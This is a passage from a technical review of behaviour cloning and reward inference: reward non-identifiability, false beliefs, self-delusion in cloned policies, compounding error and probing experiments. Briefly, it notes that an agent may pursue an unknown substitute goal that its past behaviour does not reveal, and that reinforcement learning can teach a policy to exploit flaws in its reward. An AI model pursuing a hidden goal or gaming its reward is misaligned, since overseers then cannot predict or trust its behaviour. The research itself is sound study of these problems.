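1. Any program for a reward and planner can be turned into a program for the policy with one short addition, which applies the planner to the reward. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
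2. Each explanation in the table needs only a few lines on top of a program for the policy. For the rational driver, those lines give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy would do and then pick the highest reward.

All three are therefore nearly as simple as the simplest possible explanation. A person's true reward and planner are also about as simple as their opposites, which differ only by two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether someone wants a thing or its opposite.

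Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any account people would accept as reasonable is considerably longer than the explanations in the table, because it has to state the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need to include such details. Their claim about length is a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. The result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on this conjecture, but it does assume a programming language in which operations such as negation are short.

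The log-loss depends only on the policy, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. This does no harm to prediction. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the result, compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes identical predictions, and notes that a physicist could use either. Preferences are different because people want to act on them. A robot that tried to help the driver would do opposite things depending on which explanation it was built on.

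This does not show that real networks learn anti-rational explanations. Networks don't search for the shortest program, and training may favour some equally accurate solutions over others for reasons the proof doesn't cover. But if a network does represent the driver's goal in the ordinary sense, something other than its prediction loss must explain why.

### Accurate predictions from a wrong model

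Armstrong and Mindermann's observer considers every possible planner. In practice, researchers choose a model of how people act and fit the reward to it. In a post for the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning, Steinhardt and Evans examine what happens when that model is wrong.

A person might do a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks will predict the right action on 99 of the 100 days. If it gives the boring task a probability of 0.99 every day, its average log-loss is 0.056 nats. A model that correctly represents the goal, but is uncertain enough about the details to give the right action a probability of only 0.94 each day, has a loss of 0.062 nats, so training to minimise log-loss would select the model that is wrong about what the person wants.

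Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour is more detailed than this. Someone who studies for an exam studies differently from someone who reads for fun, so a model that understood the exam would predict the details better. They reply that linguists once expected models of grammatical structure to predict text better than models that only counted short runs of words, but the counting models did better. That example is weaker evidence about large networks, because people built the structure into those grammatical models by hand, while a network can learn whatever structure helps. With enough data, the details of how someone studies probably do favour the right explanation.

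In another of their examples, a model treats a bias as a lack of skill. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. The first model assumes that she is rational apart from random noise. After six days, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally does it, the model's estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly its starting value, because the model now attributes the whole sequence to noise. A second model allows that Alice may give too much weight to immediate discomfort, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

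A large cloned policy is much more flexible than the first model. If its training data includes enough procrastinators, it can predict a burst of work on day nine without estimating how much Alice cares. The risk of assuming a wrong model then shifts to the researcher who tries to interpret what the policy has learned.

More varied data doesn't always help. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his actions well in a wide range of imaginary situations, yet most people would say he is addicted and that a helpful assistant shouldn't offer him cigarettes. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that predicting human actions is "neither necessary nor sufficient for learning human values."

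### Mistakes that come from false beliefs

People also perform badly because they are wrong about how the world works. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, treat apparent errors as sensible actions under false beliefs. Someone who skids on an icy road may have braked correctly for a dry one. An observer who assumes the driver knew about the ice will conclude that the driver is unskilled or wanted to skid.

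Reddy and colleagues first have people do tasks with known goals, and estimate which beliefs about cause and effect would make the recorded actions nearly optimal. They then use those beliefs to infer the person's goals in new tasks. In a simulated grid world, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards of users with false beliefs, but succeeded when given the estimated beliefs. The researchers also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, and the estimated beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did.

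A person's beliefs are as ambiguous as their rewards. With recordings of only one task, researchers can explain every action by supposing that the person expects any action to lead straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, or assume that the person's beliefs are not too far from the truth. Their method could in principle work without known goals, but they found that this usually made the right beliefs too hard to learn.

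A driver's single bad turn may reflect an unusual goal, low skill or an old map, and a policy can predict the turn without distinguishing between these causes. Giving the driver a new map would help to tell them apart, because it would correct a false belief but not poor steering.

### Even a known goal leaves new behaviour open

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) asks how much an agent's past behaviour reveals about what it will do in a new setting, when the observer already knows its goal. The paper is about AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any agent under four conditions. The agent has a model of cause and effect, the model correctly predicts the results of the agent's decisions in the setting where it is observed, the agent chooses whatever it expects to give the highest utility, and the observer can see that utility.

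In one example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and its utility is the patient's recovery. Among the patients it has treated, 40% had a certain level of blood pressure. All of those patients recover with A, and half recover with B. Doctors now want to use the AI for people who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at that level.

The existing data show what the AI believes about the 40% of patients who already had that blood pressure, but not what it believes would happen to the other 60% if a drug brought theirs to that level. It may expect none of them to recover, or all of them, so its expected recovery rate under the drug could be anywhere from 40% to 100% for A and from 20% to 80% for B. These ranges overlap, so the AI could prefer either treatment. If 90% of the patients had already had that blood pressure, the ranges would be 90–100% for A and 45–55% for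 B, and we could be sure it would choose A.

In general, an observer can rule out a decision only if its best case is worse than another decision's worst case. The ranges are narrower when the new condition was already common in the old data, and observing the agent in several settings can narrow them further. Several things remain open:

- If the agent learns that something has changed but the observer doesn't know how, the observer can't rule out any decision.
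- Behaviour can never show that the agent believes its decisions are unfair, in the sense that the same person would have done better or worse as a member of another group.
- If the agent is pursuing some unknown substitute for the utility the observer sees, its past behaviour places no limit on its preferences in the new setting.

The agent's beliefs about harm are easier to bound. If treatment A cures 90% of patients, the agent can believe that B would have saved at most the 10% whom A did not cure. An unknown substitute goal is also less of a problem if the observer knows how closely it tracks the visible one. If outcomes that are good by the visible measure are also good by the agent's own measure at least 90% of the time, Bellot and colleagues again obtain bounds, though wider ones.

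This does not conflict with the theorem about general agents in the previous section. That theorem recovers a model of the world from a policy that succeeds at a very wide range of goals, and the medical AI has only one. Most human demonstrators also don't meet all four of Bellot and colleagues' conditions. A driving log contains no measure of how satisfied the driver was, and drivers have false beliefs even about familiar roads. We can therefore probably infer less from such a log than the paper's bounds allow.

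### Assuming that people are roughly rational

People often agree about one another's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible. One such assumption is that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which would be enough to rule out the anti-rational driver. The noisily rational rule is a much stronger assumption of the same type.

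Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely right, so we need to know how much error each one tolerates. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises some discouraging earlier proofs. An observer who assumes noisy rationality is guaranteed to infer the right optimal behaviour only for people who take the best action more often than any other. When actions vary continuously, as in steering, a tiny error in the assumed model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

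### Watching people in varied environments

Moving the bakery would show whether the driver likes the road or the bread. More generally, Cao and colleagues prove that we can recover a noisily rational person's reward up to a constant if we observe them acting on the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors $\gamma$.

The formula for $r(s,a)$ shows why. Each environment has its own policy and unknown $V$, but the reward on the left is the same. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives linear equations. With $|S|$ possible situations there are $2|S|$ unknown values, and one degree of freedom always remains because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change either policy. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that two experts are enough exactly when the equations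 determine everything except this constant, which means their matrix has rank $2|S|-1$.

This result requires that people fit the noisily rational model and have the same reward in both environments. It also does not rule out the anti-rational driver, who would follow the bakery to the other road just as reliably as the rational one. Large collections of recordings contain many environments, but they rarely identify one person pursuing the same goal in two of them.

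### Learning from labelled examples

Schwarzer and colleagues collect behaviour from tasks whose rewards they know, and train a network to predict the reward from the behaviour. The method needs no theory of how people act. They prove that, with unlimited data and a network that fits the data as well as possible, the method's estimate approaches the best average guess anyone could make from the behaviour.

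The method was tested on simulated robot arms, using 1,280 training tasks in the main experiments. In one test the arm had to pick up an object and move it to a target, but the demonstrations only reached towards the target and never touched the object. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the target on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Plain behaviour cloning made no progress. In a simpler reaching task, some demonstrators consistently reached for the wrong place, including the mirror image of the target. The method still learned good rewards as long as each wrong place corresponded to one right place.

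The mirror-image demonstrators resemble the anti-rational driver, and labels allowed the network to interpret them correctly. But those labels came from a simulator whose rewards the researchers had written. For people, we know the reward only when someone has assigned the task or when we trust what they tell us about their aims. The proof also requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training examples, so a method trained on people following instructions may misjudge people who choose their own goals. Ordinary behaviour cloning uses no such labels, so these results don't show that it would learn the same thing.

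### Reading a reward out of a next-token predictor

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that every language model trained to predict the next token already contains a general reward function, equivalent to one learned by inverse reinforcement learning.

Li and colleagues treat the scores that a language model converts into next-token probabilities as the values $Q(s,a)$ of a noisily rational author. They then work backwards to a reward for each token, using the formula for $r(s,a)$ with $\gamma$ equal to 1. When they add up the rewards over a whole response, most of the $V$ terms cancel:

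$$r(\text{response})=\alpha\log\pi(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt})+V(\text{prompt}).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so the reward ranks those responses only by the probability the model assigns to them. This is a noisy version of the rational driver in the table, who was rewarded for doing whatever they were going to do. If most authors repeat a mistake, it will receive a higher reward than the truth.

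Li and colleagues accept that nobody can recover the true reward, even with full knowledge of the expert's policy. Their proof concerns comparisons between two responses and assumes that the people who wrote the training text were optimal apart from the noise. This assumption may be reasonable for carefully written answers, but it fits internet text poorly.

In practice, the reward did about as well as the best of four specially trained reward models on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses. It was right 70.2% of the time, and the best trained model 70.1%. On the pairs that the benchmark classes as hard, it scored 49.4%, about the same as guessing, though three of the four trained models did worse. The underlying model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had also been trained to follow instructions, so its preferences may have come from that training rather than from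 predicting ordinary text.

Li and colleagues also used the reward to train a mathematics model further, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The reward favours probable responses, so this training favours answers the model was already likely to give. The score may therefore have risen because the answers became less random, rather than because the method uncovered a hidden goal.

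### Looking inside the demonstrator

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest one more source of evidence. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one pair of cards would let Bob win, and he is playing as though he has it, but Alice stays in. She may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing. In this hand, each reward is the exact negative of the other.

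She might be staying in because she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or because she wants to please Bob and has judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. Her action is the same either way, but anyone who could read the procedure in her head, and knew what each part of it stood for, could tell which reason she had.

Researchers can't inspect Alice's procedure, but they can examine a network trained to predict her. For this hand, either procedure would give the network the same loss, and so would a rule that stays in with strong cards and doesn't refer to money or Bob. Probes and interventions can reveal which of these the network uses. Their results are evidence about Alice only if there is reason to think training reproduced her way of deciding as well as her decisions.

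## Theory: why a good predictor can mislead itself when it acts

When a policy only predicts a demonstrator, the demonstrator chose every action in the history it uses. When the policy drives the car itself, it samples each action from its own predictions and adds that action to the history it uses to predict the next one. The averaging formula from the first theory section still treats every action in the history as evidence about the demonstrator's goal, skill and knowledge, including actions the policy chose itself.

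### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues use a game with two boxes to show what can go wrong. One box contains a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize, $a$ the box the player opens and $o$ what the player finds. A model learns from recordings of many games, which include $a$ and $o$ but never $\theta$.

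As a predictor, the model works perfectly. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with probability 1, and the prize is always there.

Now the model plays in the expert's place. It opens each box with probability one half, because that is what it predicted for the expert. Suppose it opens box 1. In the recordings, box 1 always held a prize when the expert opened it, so the model again predicts a prize with probability 1, although the true probability is one half. More recordings wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the expert as well as anyone could without knowing the secret.

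There are two ways to update the probability of $\theta$ after a move. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total over both boxes gives the actual probabilities:

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\;\propto\;P(o\mid\theta,a)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)$$

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\;\propto\;P(o\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta)$$

The first formula is correct when the expert chose the action, and the second when the model did. They differ only in the factor $P(a\mid\theta)$, the probability that an expert would open box $a$ if the prize were in box $\theta$. The do-operator, $\mathrm{do}(a)$, comes from causal inference and means that something outside the usual process set the action to $a$, so the action carries no information about its usual causes. The action's effects still count as evidence. Under the second formula, the probability that the prize is in box 1 stays at one half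 until the model observes what is inside. If the box contains a frog, the probability that the prize is in box 2 becomes one. The first formula is undefined if a frog appears, because it gave that outcome a probability of zero.

### A slot machine with five arms

Experts make mistakes and evidence is noisy, so Ortega and colleagues also tried a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

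Suppose the model pulls arm 3 at random and wins nothing. The probability that arm 3 is the best should fall from 20% to 8%. If the model treats its own pull as an expert's, the probability rises to 33%, because an expert's pull multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by six and the failure to win only divides them by three. In three sample runs of 20 rounds, a model that made this mistake got stuck on the wrong arm twice, while a model that used the do-operator found the best arm in all three of its own.

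Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran the same kind of game for 2,000 steps, using the exact formulas rather than a trained network. They varied the expert's error rate and the noise in the feedback, and found a sharp boundary between settings where the model that counted its own pulls as an expert's eventually did as well as the expert, and settings where it settled on a random arm and was right one time in five.

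Once the model favours a wrong arm, its own pulls keep adding evidence for that arm, while the payouts add evidence against it. With the payouts above, the evidence from the pulls outweighs the evidence from the payouts if the expert chooses the best arm more than about 43% of the time, which explains the boundary. A more skilled expert therefore makes the delusion worse, because a skilled expert's actions are better evidence of which arm is best. Swamy and colleagues' results fit this, since models of less reliable experts could cope with noisier feedback.

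### Using the do-operator in practice

A policy that treats its own past actions as interventions performs Thompson sampling, a standard method for acting under uncertainty. At each step it draws one value of $\theta$ from its current beliefs and does what the expert would do if that value were true. Ortega and colleagues note that under broad conditions the policy's behaviour converges to the expert's. *Vintix II* (2026) reports signs of Thompson sampling in a transformer trained to predict expert actions. The transformer's distribution over actions narrowed as its input grew to 500 steps of demonstration. Because those steps came from demonstrators, the test can't show whether the transformer would discount its own actions as evidence about $\theta$.

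Such a policy is hard to learn from recordings. If the policy picks a different arm from the recorded expert, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next, and another recording that starts with that arm may come from a game with a different $\theta$. Ortega and colleagues therefore keep the expert in the training loop. The policy acts, the expert reveals which arm they would have picked, and the log-loss applies to the expert's answer while the history keeps the policy's own action.

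Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, avoid the need for an expert by letting the policy explore and learn how $\theta$ affects the environment's responses. They also prove that recordings alone are enough given infinitely many, infinitely long demonstrations in which every situation and action keeps recurring. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) suggests using fewer resources by learning most of the task from recordings, then removing the delusion with some training on live interaction.

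The problem disappears if the observations already reveal $\theta$, as a label on the box would. The problem is also small when the environment's responses provide most of the evidence about $\theta$. In Vuorio and colleagues' example, drivers slow down for invisible ice because they have heard the weather forecast. A clone that hasn't heard it may take its own high speed as evidence that there is no ice. The clone will correct this mistake if its wheels slip soon enough, but on a road with only a few icy bends the slip may come too late.

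### Inferring goals and skill from one's own actions

A policy should sometimes treat its own actions as evidence about its goal. One example is a policy cloned from the travellers at the row of junctions, with no passenger and no destination of its own. After randomly going left, it infers that its goal is probably on the left and keeps going that way, so its journeys have exactly the same statistics as the recorded ones. If it ignored its own moves, it would choose at random at every junction, which no traveller in the data did.

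If the same clone drives a taxi without being given the passenger's destination, the inference is wrong. After making two left turns, it assigns a probability of 0.886 to a destination on the left, when the true probability is still one half. The difference is that the passenger's destination is a fact outside the policy, and it affects what happens when the taxi arrives. Inferring a goal from the history helps the policy act consistently, but it can't reveal what someone else wants when the only evidence is the policy's own guesses.

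Skill works in a similar way. Suppose the goal is visible and the travellers are the same mix of experts and novices as before. The clone starts with a 0.775 chance of moving the right way. If its first move is wrong, the probability it assigns to being an expert drops to 0.11, and its chance of getting the next move right falls to 0.64. Over many long journeys, the clone settles at the novice's error rate in half of them. It imitates the whole group faithfully, but it doesn't perform as well as an engineer who wanted an expert would need.

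Language models show a similar pattern. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total over many turns, and replaced some of their earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect with a correct history but still got worse with a faulty one. Models trained to reason before answering were unaffected. This is what we would expect from a model that infers the author's skill from the text so far, but a model that simply continued the pattern of errors would behave the same way.

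### Copying people who know more

The expert in the box game never asks where the prize is, so a perfect clone never asks either. Leo Gao argues from this kind of case in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* that when a demonstrator knows something the model doesn't, the clone in effect guesses the missing fact and then acts as confidently as if it had observed it. This follows from the averaging formula, since sampling from the average is the same as drawing a $\theta$ and then doing what someone who knew $\theta$ would do.

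The do-operator doesn't solve this problem, because Thompson sampling follows the same procedure. The corrected model assigns only a 50% probability to finding a prize, but it still opens a box without asking. If the recorded experts announced where the prize was, the model would announce a location too and be wrong half the time, even though its next-word probabilities would be well calibrated.

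Gao points out that when this failure happens, the model gives no sign that it was missing information. The failure can also happen when nothing is hidden from the model. A model that is worse than its demonstrator at mental arithmetic will use a calculator as rarely as the demonstrator did, and a model that knows more than its demonstrator will ask unnecessary questions. Gao expects reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on rewards for its own actions, to help because overconfidence lowers the reward. However, reinforcement learning may also teach the policy to exploit flaws in how the reward is defined.

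Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, ran an experiment similar to Gao's case. They had a language model solve mathematics problems with and without the correct solution in view. It used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" 8.8 times per answer with the solution and 182.5 times without. They then trained the model on 800 correct answers, either all written with the solution in view (aided) or all written without it (unaided), and tested it without solutions. On the AIME24 competition problems, the model scored 54.8% before this training, 51.0% after training on the unaided answers and 20.2% after training on the aided ones. The aided answers were also about a sixth as long as the unaided ones, so the model may have lost useful reasoning steps as well as caution.

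In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), student models that had learned from a teacher with access to the solution wrote phrases like "the given solution" even when they had only the question. The evidence on stated confidence is less clear. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that learning from a better-informed teacher makes overconfidence worse. One model's average confidence on science questions rose from 90% to 97%, but its accuracy rose from 31% to 49%, so the gap narrowed.

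### Compounding error

A clone can also fail because small prediction errors can add up to a large loss over a long task. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how large that loss can be. Suppose a policy differs from the expert with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert meets, and the loss at each step is at most 1. Over $T$ steps, the policy's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, that is 10, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only one step. The difference comes from distribution shift. An early mistake can lead the policy into situations the expert does not meet, where it may go wrong at every remaining step.

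Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, which collects corrections:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each one.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on all of it, and return to step 2.

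The extra cost then grows roughly as $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. *The Blindfolded Controller* (2026) notes that this requires an expert who can give an action for any situation, which recordings can't do.

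Foster and colleagues show that the number of demonstrations needed for cloning with the log-loss can grow in proportion to $T$ rather than quadratically. This holds if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the network can represent the expert's policy and applies it at every step. Human demonstrators are less consistent, and for such experts quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially when actions are continuous, as in steering.

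Compounding error shrinks as the policy's predictions improve, but self-delusion can persist even when the predictions are perfect. Corrections help with both. Swamy and colleagues trained a clone to control a simulated robot that had to run at a target speed only the expert could see. The clone performed worse when it was given the last five steps of history, but policies trained on corrections with DAgger had no comparable drop. Corrections don't solve Gao's problem, because an expert who knows where the prize is will still name a box rather than ask.

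The two kinds of failure can also combine. If a small steering error makes a clone drift towards the kerb, its history resembles that of a driver about to park. A policy that infers goals well may therefore stop the car, while one that infers skill may start to steer like a learner.

### KlaskTron: better prediction without better play

In the tabletop game Klask, two players move magnetic pegs from under the board and try to knock a ball into each other's goal. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) cloned an expert program that had learned a simplified version of the game by reinforcement learning. They trained clones on amounts of play ranging from 80,000 time steps (27 minutes) to 5 million (28 hours), with five training runs for each amount. With more data, the share of the variation in the expert's moves that the clone could predict rose from 44% to 67%, but its results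 in play stayed flat, at about 0.015 goals below the expert per episode of at most five seconds.

Sohm and colleagues attribute the plateau to compounding error. The game had no lasting secret, such as the location of a prize, so self-delusion is an unlikely cause. But they tested only one small network, and they haven't separated the effect of the opponent from that of the clone's own mistakes. They also say they blanked out the velocity readings when training their clones. If they did so here, the clone lacked information that the expert used, and more data couldn't have made up for it.

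The best evidence for their explanation comes from a physical robot, where the same person played against both the original program and the clone trained on 5 million steps. The clone engaged the ball 31% less often than the program. In the slowest tenth of cases, the clone took more than 5.6 seconds to get back to the ball after losing contact, while the program took more than 3.4 seconds.

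## Experiments with artificial demonstrators whose goals are known

Recordings of people don't include their goals, so researchers who want to check whether a network has inferred a goal correctly use programs as demonstrators. They give each program a goal, train a network on its behaviour, and use the known goal as a label to check what they can read out of the network. A program with the opposite goal that always chose the worst actions for achieving it would produce the same recordings, but the experimenters know which program they wrote. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, argue that without such labels nobody can distinguish a model that infers mental states from one that has only learned something correlated with them.

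### Early experiments: four kinds of driver and ToMnet

*Simultaneous Policy Learning and Latent State Inference for Imitating Driver Behavior* used 33 simulated cars on an oval track, each driven by one of four programs. Passive drivers aimed for 10 metres per second and kept a long gap to the car in front. Tailgaters aimed for 15 and followed closely. Speeders and aggressive drivers aimed for 30, but only the aggressive ones followed closely. One network, the encoder, compressed a recording of a car into two numbers. A second network used those numbers and the current situation to predict the car's acceleration and turning.

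The researchers did not give the networks the number of driver types, but the encoder's output values formed four largely separate groups. The policy also used these values. When the researchers set them by hand, the simulated car settled at about 10, 15 or nearly 30 metres per second, depending on the values chosen.

This policy predicted speeds several seconds ahead better than ordinary clones did, including one with a memory of the preceding five seconds. But the comparison favoured this policy, because its encoder had first read the whole trajectory that the policy then had to reproduce.

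Rabinowitz and colleagues took a similar approach in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). Their system, ToMnet, compresses recordings of an agent's past behaviour into a summary, then combines the summary with the current situation to predict what the agent will do. The summary plays the role of $\theta$, the demonstrator's goal and skill, in the averaging formula. ToMnet could predict the behaviour of agents that were not in its training data. However, Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues point out in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) that ToMnet's training and test episodes came from the same distribution, which makes it hard to tell how abstract its learning was.

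### Hidden subgoals in a network that predicts actions

The driver study and ToMnet both had a separate component for summarising the demonstrator. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary network forms such a summary without that component, in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. Their demonstrator was a program that walked around a seven-by-seven grid. The grid had four walls and eight coloured cells, numbered 0 to 7 here, and their positions changed at random in every episode. The program had to visit six colours in a set order, taking a shortest path to each. Every order consisted of three subgoals, each of which was one of four fixed pairs of colours: 0 then 1, 2 then 3, 4 then 5, and 6 then 7.

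Kobayashi and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on these recordings, without goals or rewards. For each recording, its loss was

$$L=-\sum_t\big[\ln p(a_t\mid o_{1:t})+\lambda\ln p(o_{t+1}\mid o_{1:t})\big].$$

The first term is the log-loss of behaviour cloning, where $o_{1:t}$ are the observations so far. The second term trains the network to also predict the next observation, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term.

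They then froze the network and fitted linear probes to each layer to read out the current subgoal. Accuracy was about 30% in the early layers and jumped to about 50% roughly midway through the network, compared with 25% for random guessing. The probes also gave the right subgoal a higher probability as the program's movements made its destination clearer. In networks trained for more than 100,000 steps, the probes became less accurate close to the output.

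An accuracy of 50% is well above chance, but the recordings contain enough information to do much better. Once the program has stepped on colour 0, it must be heading for colour 1, so the subgoal is certain on every second walk. The training tasks also allow only two of the other pairs to follow each pair. An observer who remembered the visited colours but ignored the direction of movement would be right 25% of the time on the first walk, 50% on the third and fifth, and 100% on the second, fourth and sixth. If the walks are about equally long, the average is 71%.

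The network may store the missing information in a form that a linear probe can't read, or may not have inferred it. The 50% is also an average over ten networks, so some may have done much better than others. The probes are good evidence that the networks represent something about the subgoal, but not that this representation is accurate.

### Controlling the activations

To test whether subgoals could control the network's actions, Kobayashi and colleagues changed its activations. They fitted a matrix $U^{(g)}$ for each subgoal $g$ and used it to alter the activations $e$ at one layer:

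$$e\leftarrow e+U^{(g)}e.$$

They fitted the matrices on demonstrations labelled with the true subgoals and left the network's own parameters unchanged. They then set a task of six subgoals in a row, twice as many as in training, and switched on the matching matrix at each stage. None of the task's transitions between subgoals had occurred in training. The network succeeded in a high proportion of trials, compared with about a one-in-a-million chance without the matrices. Control worked best near the middle layer.

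This is good evidence that the network contains general routines for reaching each pair of colours, because the layout changed every time and a fixed linear change to the activations could hardly compute a route around walls by itself. It is weaker evidence that the network normally chooses a routine by inferring the demonstrator's subgoal, because the researchers fitted the matrices to produce the right actions and did not alter the quantity the probes read. The matrices were also applied at a different location from the probes, which worked from the middle of the network to its last layer. Ehrlich and colleagues' test on automata was more direct, because it replaced the belief itself.

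Kobayashi and colleagues then tried to find the subgoals without labels. They trained a second network, the metacontroller, to read whole recordings and produce its own matrices that would improve the frozen network's predictions. It also learned when to switch matrices, and its switches matched the program's changes of subgoal almost perfectly. When they trained both networks together from scratch, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start. The difference suggests that ordinary prediction training had already organised the first network's activations around subgoals. This is probably the study's best support for the claim about cloning.

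They also tried the method on the "ant", a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach coloured cells by moving eight joints. They took the metacontroller's internal code for visiting one colour and applied it partway through a journey in a different layout. The ant then reached that colour in 36% of trials, compared with 23% without the code. When the colour had never followed the previous one in training, the rate rose from 10% to 24%. The codes carry over to new situations but often fail to redirect the robot.

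These networks weren't trained purely by behaviour cloning, because they also had to predict observations. When $\lambda$ was very low, so that training depended almost entirely on actions, some networks developed no subgoals that the matrices could control. Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that this is a peculiarity of their grid world. For the ant they set $\lambda$ to 10, which weighted observations heavily. The study is therefore better evidence about networks that predict both observations and actions than about those that predict only actions.

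### How early a network can identify the goal

Fedozzi, Nagai and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Neural Processes for Self-Supervised Goal Discovery in Action Imitation*, studied how soon a goal can be read from a network's internal state. They used images and joint angles from a simulated robot arm that either grasped or moved an object. Three networks learned to use one to five observed moments to predict the image and joint angles at any requested moment. A fourth learned only to reconstruct the moments it received. The researchers then froze all four networks and fitted classifiers to tell the two actions apart.

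The classifier did no better than chance on the reconstruction network. On the original prediction network, it worked with observations from the end of the action but not from the beginning. It could identify the action from its beginning only on the version with attention, a mechanism that weights some observations more than others.

Prediction therefore seems to encourage a network to represent goals more than reconstruction does, although the two networks also had different architectures. With only two actions to distinguish, the classifier could also have relied on a slight difference in how the arm approached the object, without recognising what the movement was for.

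Doering and colleagues used more goals. Their simulated pedestrians walked to one of 24 places in six categories, such as places to get food. Each pedestrian had fixed preferences and might falsely believe that some places were closed. The program chose a category, then a place in it that the pedestrian believed was open, and the pedestrian walked there by a nearly shortest route.

The network received ten earlier journeys and five recent ones by the same pedestrian, along with the first part of the current path. It estimated the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, then predicted the destination from those estimates and the current path. Training supplied the true preferences, beliefs and destinations, so this was not behaviour cloning. The experiment measures what a network can recover about a goal when it has these labels to learn from.

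The network predicted destinations about as well for new pedestrians as for those in the training data, probably because the new pedestrians' earlier journeys revealed their preferences. With half the path visible, it was right 36.3% of the time for pedestrians from the training data and 36.1% for new ones. With the full path, it was right 55.6% and 56.9% of the time. Always choosing the place that the pedestrian had visited most often was right 12.3% and 15.4% of the time.

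Doering and colleagues then measured the gain from building preferences and beliefs into the architecture. They trained a matched network on the same inputs and labels, but let it predict the destination from its own internal summaries, without going through the explicit estimates. Both networks then had to predict the destinations of pedestrians whose patterns of false belief were absent from training. The table gives the percentage of correct destinations:

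| Share of path seen | Matched network, known pedestrians | Structured network, known pedestrians | Matched network, new pedestrians | Structured network, new pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16.3 | 19.4 | 17.5 | 17.3 |
| 50% | 28.5 | 34.4 | 28.8 | 38.0 |
| 75% | 40.3 | 47.9 | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| 100% | 43.6 | 51.9 | 44.9 | 55.9 |

With the full path, the structure added about 8 percentage points for known pedestrians and 11 for new ones. The beliefs contributed little to accuracy. On the ordinary tests, a version without beliefs scored within one point of the full network, while a version without preferences did much worse.

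A full path ends at the destination, so even 56% is surprisingly low. A Bayesian program with the pedestrians' route-finding rule built in was right 93% of the time on full paths, but only 34.8% on half paths. Doering and colleagues explain that their networks average over all the points of a path, which reduces the influence of the last one. The results for nearly complete paths therefore reflect this design choice more than any difficulty in inferring the goal.

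With half the path visible, replacing the network's estimate of a pedestrian's preferences with one limited to another category raised the predicted probability of places in that category by an average of 34 percentage points. This shows that the network uses its estimates, but the researchers had designed it to feed them directly into its predictions, so the result doesn't show whether an ordinary clone would learn to work this way.

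### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

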